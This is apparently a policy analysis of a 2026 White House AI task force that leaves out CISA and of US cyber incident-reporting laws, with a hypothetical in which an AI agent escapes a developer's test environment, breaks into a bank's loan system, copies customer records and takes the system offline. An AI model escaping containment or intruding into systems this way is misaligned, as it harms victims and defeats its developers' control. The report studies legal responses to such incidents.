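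Andersen had talked about this problem the day before. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reported his argument that operators should build systems to survive any disruption, whether from an attacker or "a bad patch". He worried that people had perhaps forgotten this in the excitement over flaws found by AI. The task force would benefit from hearing that, but Andersen said it at a public conference, so CISA does not need a seat to make its advice available.

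Defenders of the arrangement could reply that the task force is a small policy group and can get its technical knowledge from others. Good evidence supports part of this. The group has no legal powers, its main product is a report, and it has asked PCAST, the president's science advisers, to study the risks to infrastructure. Clayton also works with the NSA, whose staff know a great deal about hacking.

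The task force has already gone beyond writing policy. It told every AI company to disclose incidents immediately, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system to receive their reports. Military and intelligence expertise also has limits here. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, formerly worked on cyber policy at the Defense Department. He told McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, that people often wrongly assumed the department defended all American networks, when the civilian part of that job had gone to CISA.

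### Who knows the operators

The experts in Geller's November report worried about the task force's work with infrastructure operators, which is mostly voluntary. A utility manager who gets a call from an unfamiliar White House group may pass it to a lawyer, who may advise saying as little as possible. The same manager might speak freely to a CISA adviser who helped with an emergency drill last year.

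CISA has many contacts. It told Congress in January 2026 that it had supported more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in the previous year and sorted through more than 30,000 incidents at its operations centre, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). These are CISA's own figures and do not measure how much the victims benefited, but they suggest that thousands of organisations had recently dealt with the agency, which no member of the task force could easily match.

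Small operators probably need those contacts most. James Lewis, a former U.S. cyber diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told McKay that he met a large state's association of water utilities in about 2024 and found it "helpless". Many of its members had about 12 employees, one of whom did cybersecurity in his spare time. Lewis thought such utilities suffered from not having CISA behind them. But he met them before the cuts, when CISA was at full strength and had not solved their problem.

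The task force could work through the sector risk management agencies instead of CISA. For power, water and banking, this is a strong reply to concerns about CISA's absence, because the responsible agencies know those industries well and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is already on the task force.

CISA, however, is itself the sector agency for eight of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as Johnson noted, including communications, dams, emergency services and information technology. The task force therefore cannot reach the people who run emergency call centres or dams by bypassing CISA and going to the agency that knows them best.

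CISA also still helps run Gold Eagle, which Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described as formally bringing together AI developers and providers of essential services. Evidence supports this reply too, but Gold Eagle would not be the natural place to plan for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital.

### The National Cyber Director's seat

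Cairncross's presence in October may have partly made up for CISA's absence. He could have told the others when a plan needed the agency's help or conflicted with work it was already doing, but it is not known whether he did.

On 19 November Trump announced that Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, would take over from Cairncross as acting director. He then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. Starks (2026) explained in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that a nominee cannot also serve as acting director, so Clayton took the acting post. Davies will advise him until the Senate confirms her.

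The chair of the task force therefore also runs the office that might have given it a second opinion. A former CISA official told Sabin that the change could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity decisions and concentrate authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that Clayton intended to stay only until Davies was confirmed, and that his existing jobs overlapped with cybersecurity.

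This could also make coordination easier. If the task force and the cyber office wanted to send utilities different instructions, Clayton could settle the matter himself. But the office has shrunk during Trump's second term, and Clayton, its new acting head, also runs the country's intelligence agencies, so he may not have much time to consult CISA.

### Five calls about one break-in

Duplicate requests are another possible problem, because without a clear division of work, several offices could reasonably think the same incident was theirs to handle. No named critic seems to have accused the task force of making duplicate requests. Shortly before Trump announced the group, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, called for clear accountability in federal AI leadership and for safeguards to protect infrastructure from autonomous AI.

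After an AI-driven hack of a power company, the FBI, the Energy Department and CISA would each want information for their own purposes, and Gold Eagle would need a description of any software flaw involved. The task force might then ask for a separate account, because its leaders have to brief the president.

A large company has lawyers and compliance staff to answer all of these. At a small utility, the employee filling in the forms is probably also trying to remove the intruder. If CISA were on the task force, its staff could pass on a report they already had.

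The best reply is that Trump created the task force to "coordinate" the government's dealings with operators, so it could reduce the number of calls. Michael's planned system is also for AI companies rather than utilities. Both points are reasonable, but they describe the task force's intended role, and there is no public evidence yet that it has reduced or increased the number of requests.

### Confiding in a spy chief and a regulator

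Operators may also hesitate to talk to the people in charge. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) pointed out that Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and that his AI job has him leading discussions about domestic technology and economic policy. American intelligence agencies focus mostly on other countries and face legal limits on collecting information about Americans. A company might want to know who would see its incident report and how long they would keep it.

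Andrew Ferguson presents a more ordinary risk, because his Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated poor data security as an unfair or deceptive practice. If a private hospital company promised patients it would protect their records and then left a server open to an AI agent, its lawyers would be reckless to let it describe the mistake freely to a group that includes Ferguson. Banks and phone companies have less to fear because they have exemptions from FTC authority.

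CISA generally cannot punish an operator for bad security, which is an advantage here. McKay recalled that Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, often stressed that the agency did not intend to become a regulator. The advantage may shrink once CISA can require incident reports. Companies have also worried about what happens to information they give CISA, so they valued the legal protections of the advisory council that the administration closed in 2025.

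The task force's defenders could say that operators need not confide in Clayton or Ferguson, because CISA and the sector agencies could collect the details and give the task force a summary without names. Clayton could also give operators useful information in return, since his agencies may know which foreign hackers are using AI and what they are after. This arrangement is sensible, but the administration has not said it will work this way. No operator appears to have said publicly that it would refuse to talk to the group, so the objection is also untested.

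### Whether a depleted agency could help

The most awkward objection for CISA's supporters is that the agency may no longer have much to contribute. Lewis told Axios in May that a secondary role was probably the best that could be expected for it. In November, when McKay asked him about the point at which CISA stops being functional, he said, "We've reached it."

CISA's losses are well documented, and it had little influence on AI policy even before the task force existed. But Lewis also thinks small utilities need the help that CISA can no longer give them. If he is right, the task force's job is harder without a healthy CISA, and leaving the agency out does not make it easier. Sending one experienced person to a meeting would take very little of CISA's staff time.

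The agency may also recover. Andersen said in November that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance and that he planned to hire at least 600 more, Sabin reported. If all 1,000 arrived and nobody left, CISA would be nearly as large as it was before the cuts. But some staff will leave, and new hires need time to get to know operators.

Brooking told McKay that Andersen's gains were "not durable" because the White House was still proposing to cut CISA's budget. He also said that most or all of the agency's remaining field operations for operators were "under the knife". That seems too strong, because the budget request would add state coordinators. His broader point is more convincing, since recruiting is difficult while the White House is asking Congress to shrink the agency.

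### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

Six weeks before Trump announced the task force, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much larger role for CISA. In a 20 August report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argued that the government should declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson reported on the proposal and interviewed Maksimov.

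Their sector would cover organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would include frontier models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Kelly and Maksimov argued that many other industries now depend on a handful of models, so one successful attack on a model or its data centres could disrupt banks, hospitals and power companies at once. Maksimov also worried about physical attacks, and Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centres.

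Maksimov said she chose CISA because Congress created it to protect infrastructure, it already manages eight sectors, and it has experience with problems that spread from one industry to another. She wanted an agency that could coordinate with every department, because AI would soon be used across finance, energy and government services.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the designation puts an industry in a special category for government attention. Companies in a designated sector can get security software, current threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. Some of the world's richest companies would receive these services, but the purpose would be to protect everyone who depends on those companies.

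Hayden expected at least frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but he thought they could fit within existing sectors such as information technology, without a new one. He noted that the space and cloud computing industries had also asked for their own designations. If every important technology gets one, the label will help the government less in deciding where to spend limited money and staff.

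Another objection is Andersen's preference for protecting particular systems rather than whole industries. Under his approach, CISA might protect a data centre that runs hospital software but not one that makes cartoon videos. That seems a better use of a small workforce, though officials would have to know what each data centre does, which could change every month.

Hayden also predicted that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments had already become prominent in the administration's AI work. Trump has not adopted the proposal.

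Designating AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector would have solved only part of the problem that the task force now faces. It would help CISA protect AI companies from hackers and give those companies an obvious agency to call, but it would not necessarily make them report what their own agents do to others. The 2022 reporting law is written for organisations that suffer an incident, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report an agent that broke into somebody else's website. A water utility would also need the same help against AI-driven attacks with or without the designation.

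### Signs of trouble

If CISA's absence matters, it should eventually cause visible problems. The task force and CISA might give operators conflicting instructions about how quickly to install fixes or whom to call. Trade associations might decline to take part in the task force's work. An AI company might tell Michael's system that its agent had entered a utility's network, and the utility might not find out for weeks because nobody knew whom to call. The task force might also use its report to assign CISA jobs that it lacks the staff to do.

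None of these problems had clearly appeared by early December. Companies did complain of "mixed signals" from Washington in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report that McKay cited, but the task force did not exist yet and the signals concerned CISA's future.

Officials did not contradict each other about the November outages, though this was a modest test. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) publicised statements by Clayton and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Andersen agreed with them about the halted flights, telling a reporter that "there's nothing we found" to indicate malicious activity. His words suggest that CISA had looked into the halt.

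However, he left most of the explaining to others. Starks reported that Andersen referred questions about the flights to the Homeland Security and Transportation secretaries, and a question about a failed NSA communications system to the Defense Department. Clayton appeared on three Sunday television programmes. A former CISA official told Sabin that the outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity. This is a fair complaint about who speaks for the government, but it is not evidence that any operator received bad advice.

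The lack of visible problems is only weak evidence that CISA's absence is harmless. The task force is two months old and does not appear to have issued any guidance to operators that CISA could contradict. Operators that keep attacks quiet are also unlikely to reveal that they are doing so. The Express Tribune reported that on 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, which suggests it thinks some are keeping quiet. But companies had that fear long before Trump left CISA out of his announcement.

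## Reporting AI-driven attacks, November to December 2026

The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to an administration statement quoted by The Express Tribune. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, told the others how work was going on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and pass on what they know about cyber threats. The members also discussed ways to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

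The administration does not appear to have published the standards or the options, so its progress is hard to judge. It is also unclear whether the standards would bind anyone, though Michael's employer, the Defense Department, could write reporting terms into its contracts with AI companies.

In October the task force had told AI companies that disclosure was "not optional". It was gentler with infrastructure companies, which makes sense because a bank that reports a break-in is usually the victim, while an AI company that reports a break-in by its own agent is admitting that it caused the incident.

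### Why victims keep quiet

A company that has been attacked often has good reasons to say as little as the law allows. Its customers may sue, and a report to the government could help them prove when the company learned of a problem and what it failed to fix. A regulator may open an inquiry. If the news gets out, customers may leave, and other hackers may try to exploit the same flaw before the company fixes it.

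Companies may also doubt that the government can keep their reports private. In October, Nextgov/FCW reported a leak of Homeland Security personnel records, and a hacktivist group claimed responsibility. The leak did not involve company reports, but a bank's lawyer could reasonably question how well the department would protect a description of the bank's unrepaired flaws.

Another worry is the loss of legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain legal advice and preparations for a lawsuit confidential. After an attack, a company's lawyers often hire a security firm to find out what went wrong, partly so that the company can claim privilege over the findings. If the company gives those findings to a government agency, it may lose that claim, and the people suing it may get to read them.

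The claim can still fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on the bank's 2019 data breach. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report for ordinary business reasons.

The task force cannot remove most of these risks. Andrew Ferguson could promise that his Federal Trade Commission would not act on what a company tells the task force, but he cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Congress can limit such lawsuits, and did so in 2015 for one kind of information.

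### What the 2015 law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is technical information that describes or identifies a threat, such as the internet address an attack came from, the commands an intruder ran or the flaw that let the intruder in. A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks the threat, such as a filter that rejects traffic from that address.

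An attack that an AI agent carries out without human orders should qualify as a threat under the law. The law defines a threat mainly by what it could do to a computer system, and does not require a human attacker.

A company may share this information with other companies, industry groups, and federal, state and local governments, but only for a cybersecurity purpose. It must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The law does not require anyone to share.

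Companies that follow these rules get several protections:

- Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving the information.
- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law.
- A company that gives it to the federal government keeps any legal privilege or trade secret protection it already had.
- The public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests.
- Regulators cannot use it to take action against a company's lawful activities.

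The law also allows companies to monitor their own networks for threats. The Express Tribune noted that some monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

The law protects only the act of sharing, so customers can still sue a bank for weak security if they have other evidence. It does not clearly cover a full account of an incident, such as an admission that a manager ignored a warning for six weeks. The government may also use shared indicators to prosecute computer crimes, which is a concern for an AI company whose agent has broken into a bank.

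### Why the law needs CISA

The 2015 law gives the Department of Homeland Security the job of receiving indicators from companies, and CISA does this for the department through an automated exchange, a web form and email. CISA must quickly pass the data to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Jay Clayton therefore already has a legal right to this information through his intelligence job.

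A company that sends indicators to the government electronically generally has to use the Homeland Security system to get protection from lawsuits. There are exceptions, including one for a regulated company talking to its federal regulator. The president can designate another agency to run a second system, but Congress ruled out the Defense Department and the NSA.

This is a problem for Michael's reporting system because, if the Defense Department ends up running it, an AI company that used it could lack the protection from lawsuits it would have had by sending the same data to CISA. The simplest solution would be for CISA to receive the reports and forward them to Michael. The legal risk is one reason to agree with the experts who told Geller that the task force could stumble without CISA.

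### The 11 December deadline

The cyber information-sharing law was about to expire when the task force met. Congress wrote it to last ten years, until 30 September 2025, and let it lapse that day as the government shut down. It came back into force when the shutdown ended in mid-November. A second lapse, in early 2026, lasted only a few days. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that a new GAO report on AI and cybersecurity did not mention either lapse, though the GAO reported that experts wanted a long-term renewal.

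In September 2026 Congress extended the cyber information-sharing law from the end of that month to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The law was still in force in early December but had less than a week left, and Congress does not appear to have passed a longer renewal by then.

On 2 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for about ten years. The groups, which included banks and utilities, wanted the law's protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They told lawmakers that AI threats made renewal urgent (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew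 cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

Business groups hoped to attach a long-term renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But a standoff over the law had already lasted more than a year, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His demand probably stems from the same censorship complaint that the White House has made against CISA. The law itself covers technical data about attacks, and the White House has called for a more permanent renewal. Paul will lose his chairmanship when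 Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but that is several weeks after the law expires.

Another short extension would keep the protections in force, but companies complain about short extensions too. Doc McConnell, the head of policy at the security firm Finite State, called short-term renewals "counterproductive" in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026), where "CISA" means the law, not the agency. A company has to negotiate contracts and build software before it can exchange threat data automatically, and it has less reason to do so if the legal basis might disappear in ten weeks.

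The damage a lapse would do is hard to estimate. Industry groups and federal officials have warned that companies would share less, and Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, wrote that without the law "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". There does not seem to be a public measure of how much sharing fell during the six-week lapse in 2025. Some companies may have kept sharing then because they expected Congress to restore the law, and they might be less willing to do so during a third lapse.

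A lapse would not expose companies retroactively. Congress provided that information shared while the law was in force stays protected after it expires.

### The 2022 law on incident reporting

While the 2015 law encourages companies to share information, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many of them to report cyber incidents. Congress passed it after major attacks, including one that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a large fuel pipeline, in 2021. Until then the government had relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

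Under the 2022 law, an operator must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The operator must also send updates when it learns something important. If it does not report, CISA's director can ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court.

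None of these duties apply until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, so this one should end by 30 December unless the White House extends it. Companies then usually get some time before a major rule applies, so the 72-hour deadline is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. The review also gives companies a last chance to argue for changes, as the law firm Wiley Rein told its clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

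Companies have disagreed most about whom the rule should cover and how much they should have to report. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations. It would have covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so many of the smallest utilities would not have had to report. According to Mascellino, many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other federal rules.

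The last of these complaints has some merit. A single incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The 2022 law partly addresses this by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it must send a similar report to another agency within a similar time, and that agency has agreed to pass the report to CISA.

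Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Trump replaced him in November, while the rule was apparently still under review.

The 2022 law also protects companies that report. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, and the company keeps its legal privilege. The report is exempt from freedom of information requests, and people suing the company cannot use it as evidence. Regulators generally cannot punish a company on the basis of the report alone. These protections have no expiry date, so once the rule applies, a lapse of the 2015 law will matter less for reports to CISA, though it will matter just as much for companies that want to warn each other.

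### An escaped agent at a bank

Suppose that on Monday 7 December, while the 2015 law is still in force, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment. It exploits a flaw in a regional bank's loan system, copies customers' records and knocks the system offline for a day. The bank's staff can see that someone broke in, but not that the intruder is an AI agent. On Wednesday, the developer reviews its logs and discovers what happened.

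Under a rule in force since 2022, the bank must tell its main federal regulator within 36 hours of deciding that the incident has seriously disrupted its operations. State laws will probably require it to notify the customers whose records the agent copied. If the bank's shares trade publicly, a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule also requires it to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions.

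The bank does not have to tell CISA, because for now only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to it, as Mascellino noted. The bank may still report to CISA, and may also call the FBI or warn other banks through the financial sector's information sharing centre.

If the bank chooses to report to CISA, it can use a form that the agency updated on 9 November. The form has questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, and about the intruder's behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The bank can answer these questions without knowing that the intruder was an AI. CISA hopes the extra detail will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated.

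The 2015 law protects the bank from lawsuits for sharing technical details of the attack with CISA and other banks, such as the address the agent used, the commands it ran and the flaw it exploited. The bank must leave out the loan applicants' names.

The bank might also want to tell CISA that it had known about the flaw for a month. It could do so through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, which Mascellino mentions as a way to protect voluntary reports from disclosure. The program is based on a separate 2002 law that also limits how regulators and people suing the bank can use the information. The bank has to ask for this protection when it submits the report.

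No general federal law requires the developer to tell the bank or the government that its agent broke in. The task force's October demand has no clear legal basis, the September accord is voluntary, and the 2022 law puts the reporting duty on the victim.

A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a one-day halt in loan applications might not count.

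The developer may still tell the bank, and should, because the developer's logs could show exactly which records the agent copied. It may also send technical data to CISA. The 2015 law would protect it from lawsuits over sharing the data, but the bank could still sue it over the break-in. The ban on regulators using shared data covers only lawful activities, so it may not apply to the break-in. Prosecutors could use the data too, although they might struggle to prove a crime if nobody at the company intended the attack.

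If the bank and the developer both report to CISA, its analysts could notice that the bank's unidentified intruder and the developer's missing agent used the same address on the same day, and tell the bank what the intruder was. That would be harder if the developer reported only to a Defense Department system.

If the attack happened a week later, on Monday 14 December, and Congress had let the 2015 law lapse, the bank would still have the same duties to its regulator, customers and investors. It could still report to CISA and ask for protection under the 2002 law, which would still be in force. The developer might be able to do the same, because its information concerns the security of a bank, but that is less certain.

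The biggest change is in what the companies tell each other. The bank would have no special protection if it warned its competitors, so its lawyers might spend days checking the message for antitrust, privacy and contract problems, and an AI agent can attack many banks in that time. The developer's lawyers would have one more reason to delay calling the bank, though their main fear, a lawsuit over the break-in itself, is not new.

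In a third version, the attack comes after the 2022 rule takes effect. The bank would then have to report the attack to CISA within 72 hours, unless its report to the bank regulator counted for both, and its report would have the 2022 law's protections. The developer would probably still have no federal duty to report, unless Michael's standards were binding by then.

### The White House release of 26 November

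The White House made its next public move just before Thanksgiving, when it published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) on the evening of Wednesday 25 November in Washington (26 November UTC). The publication followed several weeks of technology failures and cyberattacks in government and industry.

Much of the White House's planned cyber overhaul concerned work already under way. The fullest account is *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS (not the security research firm with the same initials). It lists the task force, which Trump had announced in October, and Gold Eagle, which dates from July. It also mentions CISA's CI Fortify initiative, which had existed since at least May and is meant to help operators keep essential services running during a major disruption.

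The White House's main new plan was to place its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, which advise the president. It would also integrate the National Cyber Director's office into this structure. It gave no completion date.

The plan could reduce confusion if it gives one person authority to settle disputes between agencies. It could also reduce the independence of the National Cyber Director, whose office Congress created in 2021 partly so that one senior official would concentrate on cybersecurity. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026) reports that Trump said of Cairncross, the director he had just removed, that he "didn't think that person was good enough".

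The White House said that it had exempted CISA from hiring limits, that the agency had added more than 200 people in critical jobs, and that more than 400 others were expected in the coming months. Arcand described the 200 as planned rather than already hired. The White House's version is plausible because DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, that about that many people were waiting to start.

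The hiring numbers are therefore mostly progress on an existing plan. The 400 are probably the candidates Andersen mentioned earlier in November. The exemption may be more important, because it should make departing CISA staff easier to replace. DiMolfetta reported in September that the agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, the people a small utility is most likely to meet.

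The White House also said that the government's Tech Force had hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies. Scott Kupor, whose personnel office runs the programme, reportedly leads the task force's work on infrastructure. The Tech Force engineers modernise and secure federal systems, so they cannot replace CISA's field advisers.

The release gives CISA a role in protecting infrastructure, but apparently not in the task force. Both news accounts list CISA's hiring and the task force separately, among other items. Neither account mentions the 2015 law, which was 16 days from expiring, or a role for CISA in collecting reports of AI-driven attacks.

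### Early December

According to the release, the Justice Department and the FBI would also announce a cyber defence initiative within a week. It would follow Operation Winter SHIELD, a list of ten things organisations can do to make themselves harder to hack, including strengthening login protection, fixing flaws, replacing outdated technology and keeping protected backups. The advice is sensible against both human hackers and escaped agents, but it does not address reporting.

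CISA had meanwhile tried to improve how it briefs senior officials. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's guidance to staff on what these officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's ability to respond. The guidance borrowed terms from military and intelligence planning, which could help CISA get a hearing from the intelligence and defence officials on the task force, though it may have been written with other readers in mind.

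The task force does not appear to have published its reporting standards or announced any new legal protection for infrastructure companies by 5 December. Congress then had six days left to renew the 2015 law. If it does not renew the law, companies will lose that law's protections for voluntary sharing before the 2022 law's reporting rule takes effect.

The Express Tribune reported in November that Democrats were planning a "flood" of AI bills for when they take control of Congress in the new year. They could legally require AI developers to meet the task force's demand for disclosure, but Trump could veto such a bill, and the task force's charter warns against overregulation.
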